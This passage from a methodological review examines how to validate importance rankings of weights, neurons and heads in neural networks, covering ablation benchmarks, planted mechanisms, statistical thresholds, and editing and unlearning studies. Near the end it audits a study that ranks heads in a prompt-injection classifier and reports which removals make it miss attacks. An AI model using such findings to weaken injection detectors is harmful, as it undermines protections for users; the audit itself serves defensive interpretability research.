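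The zero-out row reports ablation effects measured without approximation, yet in GPT2-XL these scores identify only one trained neuron in seven. Chang and colleagues suggest that the learned masks do better because they are learned for many neurons together, while the other scores are computed for each neuron separately.

Zero-out's low recall is probably also partly due to setting neurons to zero, which doesn't isolate where training stored the sentence. Silencing a neuron also removes whatever it did before that training, so a neuron that the model needs for ordinary grammar can rank high for every sentence. Restoring each neuron's original weights instead would have exactly zero effect for every untrained neuron, since those weights never changed. Anyone with the original weights could also find the trained neurons by comparing the two copies.

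Recall can also understate how good a score is, because training may not use every neuron it is allowed to change. If only 60 per cent of the trained neurons help to store the sentence, a perfect score would find those but find the rest only by chance. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that recall was higher when 0.1 per cent of the neurons were trained than when 1 per cent were, where Hard Concrete's recall in GPT2-XL was only 29.7 per cent. Training is less likely to leave neurons unused when fewer are available. An experimenter could check which neurons matter by resetting each trained neuron to its original weights and measuring the loss on the sentence.

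*LACUNA* also objects that this kind of injection trains the chosen weights on the new text without balancing that against general language modelling, and that it works with whole neurons. *LACUNA* instead assigns knowledge to individual parameters, which makes it a closer match for a ranking of weights.

### Removing the neurons a score selects

The second benchmark uses passages that the models memorised during their original training, and nobody knows where in the models they are stored. Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT2-XL, including famous quotations, poems, licences and mailing addresses. For each passage, they silenced the highest-scoring neurons in every layer except the lowest and measured how accurately the model continued the text. They also measured accuracy on the other memorised passages, which a precise removal should leave intact.

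The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 0.5 per cent of the neurons. The first number is for the target passage and the second is for the other passages.

| Score | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | – |
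| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

The learned masks erase more of the target but also damage more of the other text. Part of that trade-off comes from comparing removals of equal size instead of equal effect. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 0.1 per cent of the neurons by Hard Concrete lowered the score on the target by 29.2 points and on the other passages by 3.8. This was slightly more selective than removing 0.5 per cent by integrated gradients. In the same comparison on Pythia-2.8B, integrated gradients was more selective, lowering the score on other passages by 2.1 points, against 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

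Chang and colleagues report that both benchmarks rank the five scores in the same order. The learned masks lead in both, and nearly all the tests of their advantage over integrated gradients were significant. The order is less stable below first place. For example, in Pythia-6.9B, activations do better than integrated gradients in the injection table above but worse in the deletion table. The broad agreement still supports removing sets of neurons as a test when the true location is unknown, because the two benchmarks measure success in very different ways.

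Zero-out was not the best method here either, even though the benchmark works by silencing neurons. The effects of removing neurons one at a time did not predict the effect of removing many together well, as one would expect if neurons compensate for one another.

Removing the neurons selected for one mailing address also hurt the model's memory of other addresses, and similar damage occurred between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The score may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages. The deletion benchmark can't show which explanation is right, but researchers could find out by training two related sentences into separate neurons and then using the score to look for each set.

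Even correctly locating a fact may not show where to intervene. *Storage Is Not Strategy* tested a locating method on synthetic facts trained into known parts of Qwen2.5-7B.

The method in *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) correctly identified which part stored the fact in 17 of 18 pairs. The researchers then tried to make the model forget each fact by training either small added matrices or the model's original weights. Training the added matrices worked better in 35 of 36 cases, so knowing where a fact was stored was almost no help in choosing which to train. The better option matched the storage location in only 17 cases.

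### Importance under any amount of ablation

Zeroing one part tests a single amount of ablation with everything else intact. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* sets a stricter standard. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each a grid of numbers in which every row is a multiple of the same row. On a given example, each piece has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the piece by

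m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays whole, a piece with g = 0 can shrink by any amount, and a piece with g = 0.95 can lose up to 5 per cent. The network's output has to stay the same for every combination of values of r.

Small auxiliary networks learn to predict g for each piece, under a penalty that pushes every g towards zero. The pieces are learned at the same time and must add up to the original weights. Only pieces that the original network needs should keep a high g.

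This standard detects redundancy that single removals miss. For example, suppose a network outputs max(a, b) with a = b = 1. If both had g = 0, the method could shrink a to 0.3 and b to 0.5 together, and the output would fall to 0.5. At least one of them therefore needs g = 1, and the penalty drives the other's g to 0. The result correctly shows that the network needs one of the two, although which one is arbitrary. The example also shows why a causally important piece can have no ablation effect of its own, a possibility the paper acknowledges when discussing self-repair.

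The researchers tested the method on toy networks, including a kind that compresses 5 inputs into 2 numbers, or 40 inputs into 10, and then reconstructs them. Each input uses only its own column of the weight matrix, so the columns are the true mechanisms. The recovered pieces pointed in the same directions as the columns (a cosine similarity of 1.000) and were 0.993 and 1.010 times their size in the two networks. An earlier method that relied on gradient attributions had shrunk the pieces to about 0.9 times the columns' size. In the smaller network, the method could use 20 pieces, but only five had a non-negligible size.

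In a harder case, 50 neurons compute 100 functions, one per input. As expected, the method split the incoming weights into 100 pieces, one per function. The researchers had not been sure beforehand of the right answer for the outgoing weights. The earlier method had found 100 separate mechanisms there, while the new one found a single mechanism made of 50 pieces that are active together. The researchers argue that the new answer is right, partly because it reproduces the original computation more cleanly. Their argument is reasonable, but it relies partly on the method's own output to determine the right answer, so this part of the test is weaker than the first.

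The results also depended on the strength of the penalty. A penalty that was too weak left several pieces active for one input, and one that was too strong split the single outgoing mechanism into too many pieces. A good setting is easy to recognise here because the answer is known, which it isn't in an ordinary network. In toy networks with two or three layers, the results also varied with the random seed.

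Random ablations can miss rare failures. If the output changes only when ten unimportant pieces all shrink below a tenth of their size, random draws find that combination on average once in ten billion tries. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a successor method that adds adversarial ablations, which search for damaging combinations, and applies it to a language model trained on natural text. This extends the method to a new kind of model but doesn't repeat the toy test at a larger scale, because no one knows the true mechanisms of such a model.

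### Subnetworks hidden among random weights

Fischer and Burkholz (2021), in *Plant 'n' Seek*, tested scores for individual weights. They designed small networks by hand for three tasks and hid each inside a larger network of random weights. The tasks were to reproduce a ReLU unit, sort points into four classes by their distance from a centre, and trace a helix.

The small network must be hidden carefully, because its weights can be unusually large. If a neuron sums 100 inputs of size 1 with random signs, each multiplied by a random weight of typical size 1, the total is typically about 10. A planted neuron with only four weights needs them to have a typical size of 5 to reach the same scale, so sorting by magnitude would reveal it. Fischer and Burkholz therefore rescaled the planted weights and put each planted neuron in the place of a random neuron that already resembled it.

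They then pruned networks with five layers of 100 units, using magnitude, SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and random removal. With one round of scoring before training, every method, including random removal, found subnetworks that could learn the ReLU and distance tasks at moderate sparsity. None found such a subnetwork with 99 per cent or more of the weights removed, although the planted network showed that a good solution of that size existed. The methods often removed every weight in some layer, which cut the path from input to output. No method found a subnetwork that worked without further training.

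Repeating the cycle of training, pruning and resetting ten times helped. SynFlow then matched the planted network's sparsity on the distance task, but only after training the weights it kept.

The test shows that these methods fall well short of the best possible mask, but it is weaker evidence about whether their scores predict ablation effects. The planted weights do the task well on their own, but in the full network the random weights overwhelm their contribution. The loss is then already high, and removing a planted weight may hardly change it, so even exact ablation effects might not identify the planted weights. Success also doesn't prove that a method found the planted weights, because Fischer and Burkholz judged the pruned networks by their performance, and a random network can contain other solutions. For the ReLU task, any path whose five weights are all positive works, and one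 in 32 random paths is like this.

### Transformers that follow a given program

The tool Tracr compiles short programs directly into transformer weights, so the mechanism is certain. But most of the weights are zero, which makes it unrealistically easy for even a magnitude ranking to identify the important ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained small transformers to follow the same programs, and the resulting weights were distributed much like those of ordinary networks.

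The training assigns each step of the program to a component. It replaces that component's output with its output on another input, and penalises the network unless its answer changes as the program's would. This doesn't guarantee that the unassigned components are unimportant. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the network adds up three components, A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. Only A is assigned to a step of the program, and swapping its output always gives the right answer. But B and C cancel only while both are intact, so swapping B's output alone changes the network's answer. An ablation would correctly flag B as important, contradicting the supposed ground truth.

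Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the plan still affected the output of networks trained this way. They added a second penalty for any change in the answer when the output of one of these components is swapped, and trained the networks until they passed both checks on all the validation data.

In the resulting networks, resampling and mean ablation changed the output only when applied to components in the plan. Zero ablation also changed it when applied to components outside the plan. Gupta and colleagues say that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but also that researchers widely consider zero ablation unreliable. The second penalty may explain the additional effects of zero ablation, because it allows a component outside the plan to contribute a constant, which only zero ablation removes.

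Gupta and colleagues then tested how well several methods rank connections in the 16 main models. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a connection in the planted circuit above one outside it. ACDC, which removes connections and measures the effect, did best overall. A gradient score computed along a path between two inputs was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while the plain first-order score did poorly. They noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks were perfect. The first-order score fails in the same way for the one-weight network at its minimum.

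Learned masks did worse than ACDC here, but in the injection benchmark they clearly beat rankings based on the effects of single removals. The two studies ranked different units in very different models, so a method's success on one planted mechanism is weak evidence that it will find another.

### Why a planted mechanism can mislead

Planted mechanisms may be easier to find than learned ones. Injection concentrates a sentence in a few neurons, and recall rose as the number of neurons fell. Injection may also make those neurons easy to identify, for example by giving them unusually large weights. None of the five scores in the injection benchmark ranks neurons by the size of their outgoing weights alone, so the results don't show how much of the recall that ranking could achieve. It would be a useful baseline in any repeat of the test.

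A method that fails on one of these networks might still work on others, although Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't find the right circuits in their simple models won't give faithful results in leading language models. For example, if the plain gradient score failed because of unusually long training, it might do better in a network whose training stopped earlier.

Further training after a mechanism is planted can change which weights carry out the behaviour, so the original list of planted weights may no longer be accurate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that circuits for skills that depend mainly on attention change drastically when training updates the parameters, while knowledge held mostly in MLP blocks is much more resistant to change. The experimenter therefore has to test the planted weights again at the checkpoint where the scores are computed.

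## How much agreement each kind of claim needs

There is no agreed standard for how closely an importance ranking has to match measured ablation effects. The thresholds in the literature come from studies with narrower purposes. Feng and colleagues required a tau above 0.2 and a p-value below 0.05 to call oracle pruning "valid", but they were testing whether the immediate loss helps an engineer pick a mask that retrains well, not whether a score ranks weights correctly. They also don't derive the 0.2 from anything. The mean Jaccard index of 0.8 proposed as the threshold for calling a circuit stable is a test of repeatability, and a useless score can also be repeatable.

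A tau of 0.2 is a low requirement. It means that two rankings agree on the order of 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If scores and effects are jointly normal, it corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.31, and only about 6 per cent of the score's top 1 per cent belong to the true top 1 per cent. (A correlation of 0.9 gives 54 per cent.)

### Why statistical significance is too weak

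A small p-value is evidence only that the correlation is not exactly zero. With 1,000 parameters, a correlation of 0.07 is significant at the 5 per cent level, although it accounts for half a per cent of the variance and only 52 of every 100 pairs of parameters are ranked in the right order. The smallest significant correlation is roughly 1.96/√n, which is 0.36 for 30 parameters, 0.06 for 1,000 and 0.02 for 10,000. An experimenter can therefore make almost any score significant by measuring more parameters.

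A confidence interval is more useful. For a correlation of 0.07 measured on 1,000 parameters, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.13, which rules out zero but also any correlation large enough to be of use. An experimenter who had decided beforehand that the score needed a correlation of at least 0.3 would report that the score had clearly failed.

Significance tests mislead in the other direction when the null hypothesis is that the result is good. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed three strict tests of this kind for circuits. A circuit passes unless the data show a significant departure from the ideal, so it passes more easily on a small test set and can fail on a very large one because of a trivial flaw.

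Shi and colleagues also propose comparing a circuit with random circuits and fixing in advance the share it must beat, such as 90 per cent. If the circuit beats all n random circuits, the p-value is 0.9 to the power n, so getting below 0.05 takes at least 29 random circuits. Requiring the circuit to beat 99 per cent raises the minimum to 299. But random circuits may hardly work at all, so the experimenter also needs to set a minimum for the circuit's own performance.

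### Six claims in rising order of demand

The thresholds in this table are judgements, and other values are defensible. They are useful mainly because an experimenter can fix them before seeing any results. Performance is on a scale where guessing scores 0 and the intact network scores 100 per cent. "Random sets" have the same number of weights as the tested set, taken from the same layers and with similar magnitudes.

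| Claim | Proposed minimum (judgement) | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing these weights does little harm | The upper 95% limit of their joint damage is within a budget fixed in advance | Damage above the budget on held-out data from the intended use |
| These weights matter on average | The lower 95% limit of the rank correlation within layers is above 0.3, and their average effect exceeds that of 99 random sets | Random sets have the same average effect |
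| The behaviour needs this set | Removing the set destroys at least 80% of performance, more than removing any of 99 random sets | The behaviour survives the removal |
| This set suffices for the behaviour | The set alone gives at least 90% of performance, with two different replacements for everything else | Performance stays low, or random sets do as well |
| This set serves that behaviour and little else | The behaviour needs the set, and no control task loses more than a tenth as much | Control tasks suffer about as much |
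| This single weight does this job | The behaviour needs the weight, control tasks don't, and changing its signal changes the answer as the job predicts | Other weights have the same effect, or unrelated tasks also collapse |

The claim that removing a set of parameters does little harm requires no correlation between the ranking and the measured effects, since the experimenter can remove the whole set and measure the damage. It does require enough test data. Suppose the removal turns 3 per cent of answers from right to wrong and another 3 per cent from wrong to right. With 1,000 questions, the measured change in accuracy has a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points, which is too wide to confirm that accuracy fell by no more than 1 point. With 10,000 questions, the margin is about 0.5 points. If removing random sets also keeps the loss within 1 point, the claim about these weights is still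 true, but it is not evidence that the ranking works.

A claim about the average effect of a set of weights can be true even if many of them do nothing. Llama-7B's super weight has an effect of 5.4 on the loss, so a set containing it and 999 useless weights would have an average effect of 0.0054, probably far above that of a random set. The median effect and the share of weights with a measurable effect would show that most of the set is useless. A rank correlation of 0.3 is about the same as a tau of 0.2, so Feng and colleagues' threshold is reasonable for a claim about averages but far too low for any claim about particular weights. If the noise ceiling is close to 0.3, the experimenter needs better measurements before drawing a conclusion.

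To claim that a behaviour needs a set, the experimenter has to remove the entire set from the intact network. Shi and colleagues then compare the damaged and intact models example by example. If the set carries out the whole behaviour, the damaged model should score no better on examples where the intact model does well than on those where it does poorly. This comparison can reveal remaining parts of the mechanism that an average hides. If removing the set halves the model's score on every example, the average drop is large, but the two models' scores still rise and fall together, so some of the mechanism must lie outside the set. A set can also carry out a behaviour without being needed, because a backup takes over when the set is removed. The experimenter can then claim only that the set contributes to the behaviour.

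A set that passes the removal test may still not work alone, so a claim of sufficiency needs its own test. In Shi and colleagues' strict version, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the examples. They ran this test, the removal test and a test for superfluous connections on six published circuits. The two that programmers had written directly into a model's weights passed all three. The four found in trained transformers all failed the sufficiency test. Of these, the circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the other two tests, and the one for completing a program's documentation passed only the test for superfluous connections. The circuits for indirect object identification and for comparing years passed none.

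Those four circuits were still far from random subnetworks, so it would be wrong to dismiss them. But some of the field's best-known examples don't meet the standard for claiming "this circuit performs the task". A percentage of performance, measured against random sets, describes them better than a pass-or-fail verdict.

### Controls on other tasks

To show that a set of parameters serves one behaviour in particular, the experimenter also has to measure how removing the set affects performance on other tasks. The intact model must do those tasks well, since performance that starts at chance can't fall.

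Comparing the falls in performance directly can mislead, because some tasks are more fragile than others. Selecting a second set of parameters for the control task and removing that as well addresses this problem. The percentages in this table are made up.

| Set removed | Fall in arithmetic | Fall in grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for arithmetic | 40 | 10 |
| Selected for grammar, case 1 | 38 | 12 |
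| Selected for grammar, case 2 | 5 | 45 |

In case 1, removing the grammar set does almost the same damage as removing the arithmetic set. Arithmetic is therefore easier to break, and the top row alone would wrongly suggest that the first set is specific to it. Tasks lose an average of 26 points when their own set is removed and 24 when the other set is, a gap of only 2. In case 2, the averages are 42.5 and 7.5, and the gap of 35 points supports the claim that the first set is specific to arithmetic. Li and Subramani's comparison of heads and neurons used this design.

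Tests on unrelated tasks can't show that a set of parameters controls a broader behavior than its label names. In Shapira and colleagues' work on sycophancy, the side effect appeared only in a closely related control that used corrections from credible sources.

Research on editing facts gives a good example of a close control. Editing a model's belief about where Paris is shouldn't change its belief about where Marseille is. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) measures this with a neighbourhood score. The score is calculated by dividing the change in the probability of the new, false answer for the neighbouring subject by the largest possible change, then subtracting the result from 1, so a score of 1 means no change. If that probability rises from 0.02 to 0.26, the score is 1 − 0.24/0.98, or about 0.76.

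The choice of controls can make a method look more precise than it is. In *LACUNA*, models have to forget one kind of personal detail about some invented people, such as their email addresses, and retain a different kind about others. The researchers never use the same kind for both groups, because some methods performed badly when they did. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it leaves out the hardest control, which is forgetting one person's email address while retaining another's.

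A claim that removing the parameters did no damage on a control task also needs a confidence interval. With 200 questions and the same rate of changed answers as before, the margin of error is 3.4 points. If the target behaviour fell by only 5 points, this control couldn't establish that the removed parameters were specific to that behaviour.

### The case of a single weight

The super weight experiments come closest to a claim about one weight, and they show that a large effect isn't enough to tie a weight to a particular task. Llama-7B clearly depends on its super weight, but it does so for every task, so the weight isn't specific to any one of them.

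The experimenter also has to measure the other weights in the same matrix, since a claim about this weight fails if fifty others have the same effect. Restoring one weight to an otherwise ablated network would show little, because almost no weight can work alone. A better test keeps the network intact and replaces the signal the weight passes on with the one it passes on for another sentence. If the weight is supposed to carry the information that a subject is plural, using its signal from a singular sentence should change the predicted verb from "are" to "is" and leave other predictions unchanged.

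### Why finding a behaviour doesn't show where to change it

People often rank parts of a network because they want to change its behaviour, but the most important part may not be the best place to do it. Suppose a network outputs a + b, with a = 3 and b = 0. Ablating a reduces the output to 0 and ablating b does nothing, so a is responsible for the answer. But setting either a to 5 or b to 2 would make the output 5.

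Hase and colleagues tested the assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, outputs correctly. They ranked layers, not weights, using causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence so the model no longer outputs the fact, then restores the normal MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers. The layers' score is the share of the lost probability that returns. In one example, noise cut the probability that the Space Needle is in Seattle from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoring it to 0.5 would give a score of 0.54.

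They then used the ROME editing method to change one MLP matrix so that the model gave a chosen false answer, and measured the rise in that answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If facts are best edited where they are stored, edits should work better at layers with high tracing scores. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13. This was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but opposite to the predicted direction, and it accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variance. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

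Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, the tracing score alone explained 1.6 per cent, and both together explained 94.8 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate how much the exact layer matters. The average success rate was above 96 per cent in every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance presumably comes from that one layer. The high success rates also left little variation for the tracing score to predict.

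Hase and colleagues found the same result when they erased facts, strengthened them and made several other changes, using four editing methods. The choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and the tracing score never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The tracing score helped most when the edit used the same noisy input as the tracing. The pattern also held in a second model, on a second dataset and when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

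Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude only that causal tracing measures something other than the best place to edit, not that it is wrong. The study covers simple facts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

A successful edit is also weak evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined the 16 attention heads, of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed signal to these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to random heads usually didn't (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the selected ones,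 and both came close to the result of training all the attention output matrices.

They then optimised edits to single heads, and for five of 24 heads chosen at random, the edit worked as well as that full training. If those 24 are typical, between about 70 and 430 heads in the model could be edited to the same effect. A random control is therefore fair only if the random locations get edits as well suited to them as the selected location does.

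One could reply that these methods had failed to find the true location. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing the location themselves. They trained two language models on facts about invented authors, and stored a tenth of the facts using only a random 10 per cent of the MLP neurons' outgoing weights. They then tried to make the models forget those facts by changing either the same weights or a different random 10 per cent.

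Knowing the location gave no measurable advantage. The random weights did better in seven of 16 comparisons across two models, four forgetting methods and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention. Every p-value was above 0.3. With five seeds each, these results can't prove that the two locations are equally good, but the average differences were small.

*LACUNA* gives evidence on the other side. It stores invented personal data in known individual weights and checks whether forgetting methods change those weights more than others. It measures the probability that a method changes a randomly chosen storage weight more than a randomly chosen other weight. For email addresses in a 1-billion-parameter model, this probability was 0.515 for the best ordinary method, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. It was 0.915 for a method that was told which weights stored the data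 and could edit only those.

Both methods made the model stop producing the addresses. The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on other personal data and tried 200 times per person to extract the information the edits were meant to remove. Models edited with the method that used the known location leaked the least. For phone numbers and driving licence numbers, however, models edited with the best ordinary method resisted extraction equally well.

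The two studies may both be right, since Lee and colleagues tested what the models produced after forgetting, while *LACUNA* also tested whether the data could be recovered. Changing weights in many places may be enough to suppress a fact, but erasing it may require changing the weights that store it. However, the methods in *LACUNA* differ in training objective as well as in where they edit. Applying the location-aware objective to an equally large random set of weights would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of location.

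In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) distinguish the layers where a model looks up a fact from the later parts that extract it for the answer. They hypothesise that edits meant to last should target the lookup, because if the fact still reaches later layers, an attacker may find another way to extract it. Someone who wants to use an importance ranking for editing therefore needs an editing experiment that includes equally well optimised edits at random locations for comparison and an attempt to recover the original behaviour.

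### An audit of a published validation

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers Interpretability*, ranked the attention heads in a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injections, which are inputs designed to make a language model ignore its instructions. A head's score is the product of three factors: the direction and strength of its push towards one of the two answers, its share of its layer's output, and the layer's share of the total. To test the score, they removed the six top-ranked heads for attacks that the classifier caught and, separately, the six top-ranked heads for harmless prompts that it let through. They compared the results with those of removing six heads chosen by direction alone and six chosen by contribution alone.

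The table gives the damage on about 30,000 prompts. Negative numbers are improvements. F1 combines the share of attacks that the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. It was about 0.91 before any removal.

| Heads selected for | Selected by | Fall in F1 | Attacks no longer caught | Harmless prompts no longer let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught attacks | Combined score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
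| Caught attacks | Direction alone | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| Caught attacks | Contribution alone | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Harmless prompts | Combined score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| Harmless prompts | Direction alone | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
| Harmless prompts | Contribution alone | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

Bouger and colleagues conclude that combining the two parts gives "the largest performance degradation". This holds for the heads selected for caught attacks, but for the other group, direction alone did more damage than the combination.

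The heads selected for harmless prompts also fail a basic test of specificity. With those chosen by the combined score removed, the classifier caught 138 fewer attacks but correctly passed only 9 fewer harmless prompts, out of about 20,000 it had passed before. Every removal in the table mainly made the classifier miss attacks, whatever the heads were supposed to do.

The study has no random control, so nobody can tell whether removing six other heads from the same layers would have done as much damage. It also gives no confidence intervals. Chance in the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the gap between 257 and 161 lost attacks, because even if the two removals had affected entirely different attacks, the gap of 96 would have a standard error of about 20. The gap between 9 and 8 harmless prompts is too small to distinguish from chance. The choice of heads is a larger source of uncertainty,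 and measuring it would require removing randomly chosen sets of heads.

The paper also omits some details needed to repeat the test. It doesn't state what replaced the heads' outputs, and it mentions no separate data for the ablation. Its list of leading heads for caught attacks has six entries but only three different heads, so it is unclear which six the researchers removed.

The results support the modest claim that the six heads selected for caught attacks together help the classifier detect some attacks. They don't show that the score finds the most important heads or that the classifier needs them, since F1 was still 0.898 without them. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the effect was moderate and suggest that other parts of the network compensate, which they leave for future work. The experiment is better evidence that an engineer could delete these six heads with little loss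 in performance.

### A reporting checklist

A report that validates an importance ranking should state:

- **Claim:** which of the six claims it makes, and what result would have refuted it.
- **Network:** the model, the checkpoint, and whether the ranking covers weights, neurons, heads, layers or connections.
- **Score:** the formula, the treatment of signs, the order of averaging and squaring, and the data.
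- **Ablation:** the replacement value, the measure of damage, and whether the test data are separate from the scoring data.
- **Plan:** the thresholds and set sizes fixed in advance, with any later changes and the reasons for them.
- **Repeatability:** the agreement between rankings from separate batches and, where possible, from separate training runs.
- **Single removals:** how the experimenter sampled the parameters, a plot of scores against effects, and the correlations within layers and overall, with intervals.
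- **Top of the ranking:** the overlap with the largest measured effects, at the size of set that the claim concerns.
- **Joint removals:** the ablation curves in both directions, and how far the joint damage differs from the sum of the single effects.
- **Baselines:** magnitude, a strong existing score, and the median and range of at least 99 random sets matched by layer. If retraining makes 99 impractical, the number of runs.
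- **Retraining:** none, or the full recipe with results before and after, and the same treatment for the random sets.
- **Specificity:** the damage to unrelated tasks and close neighbours, with intervals, and the results of removing sets selected for those tasks.
- **Editing:** if the ranking is meant to guide changes, the results of equally well optimised edits at random locations.
- **Failures:** every ablation, task and set size tried, including those where the ranking did no better than chance.
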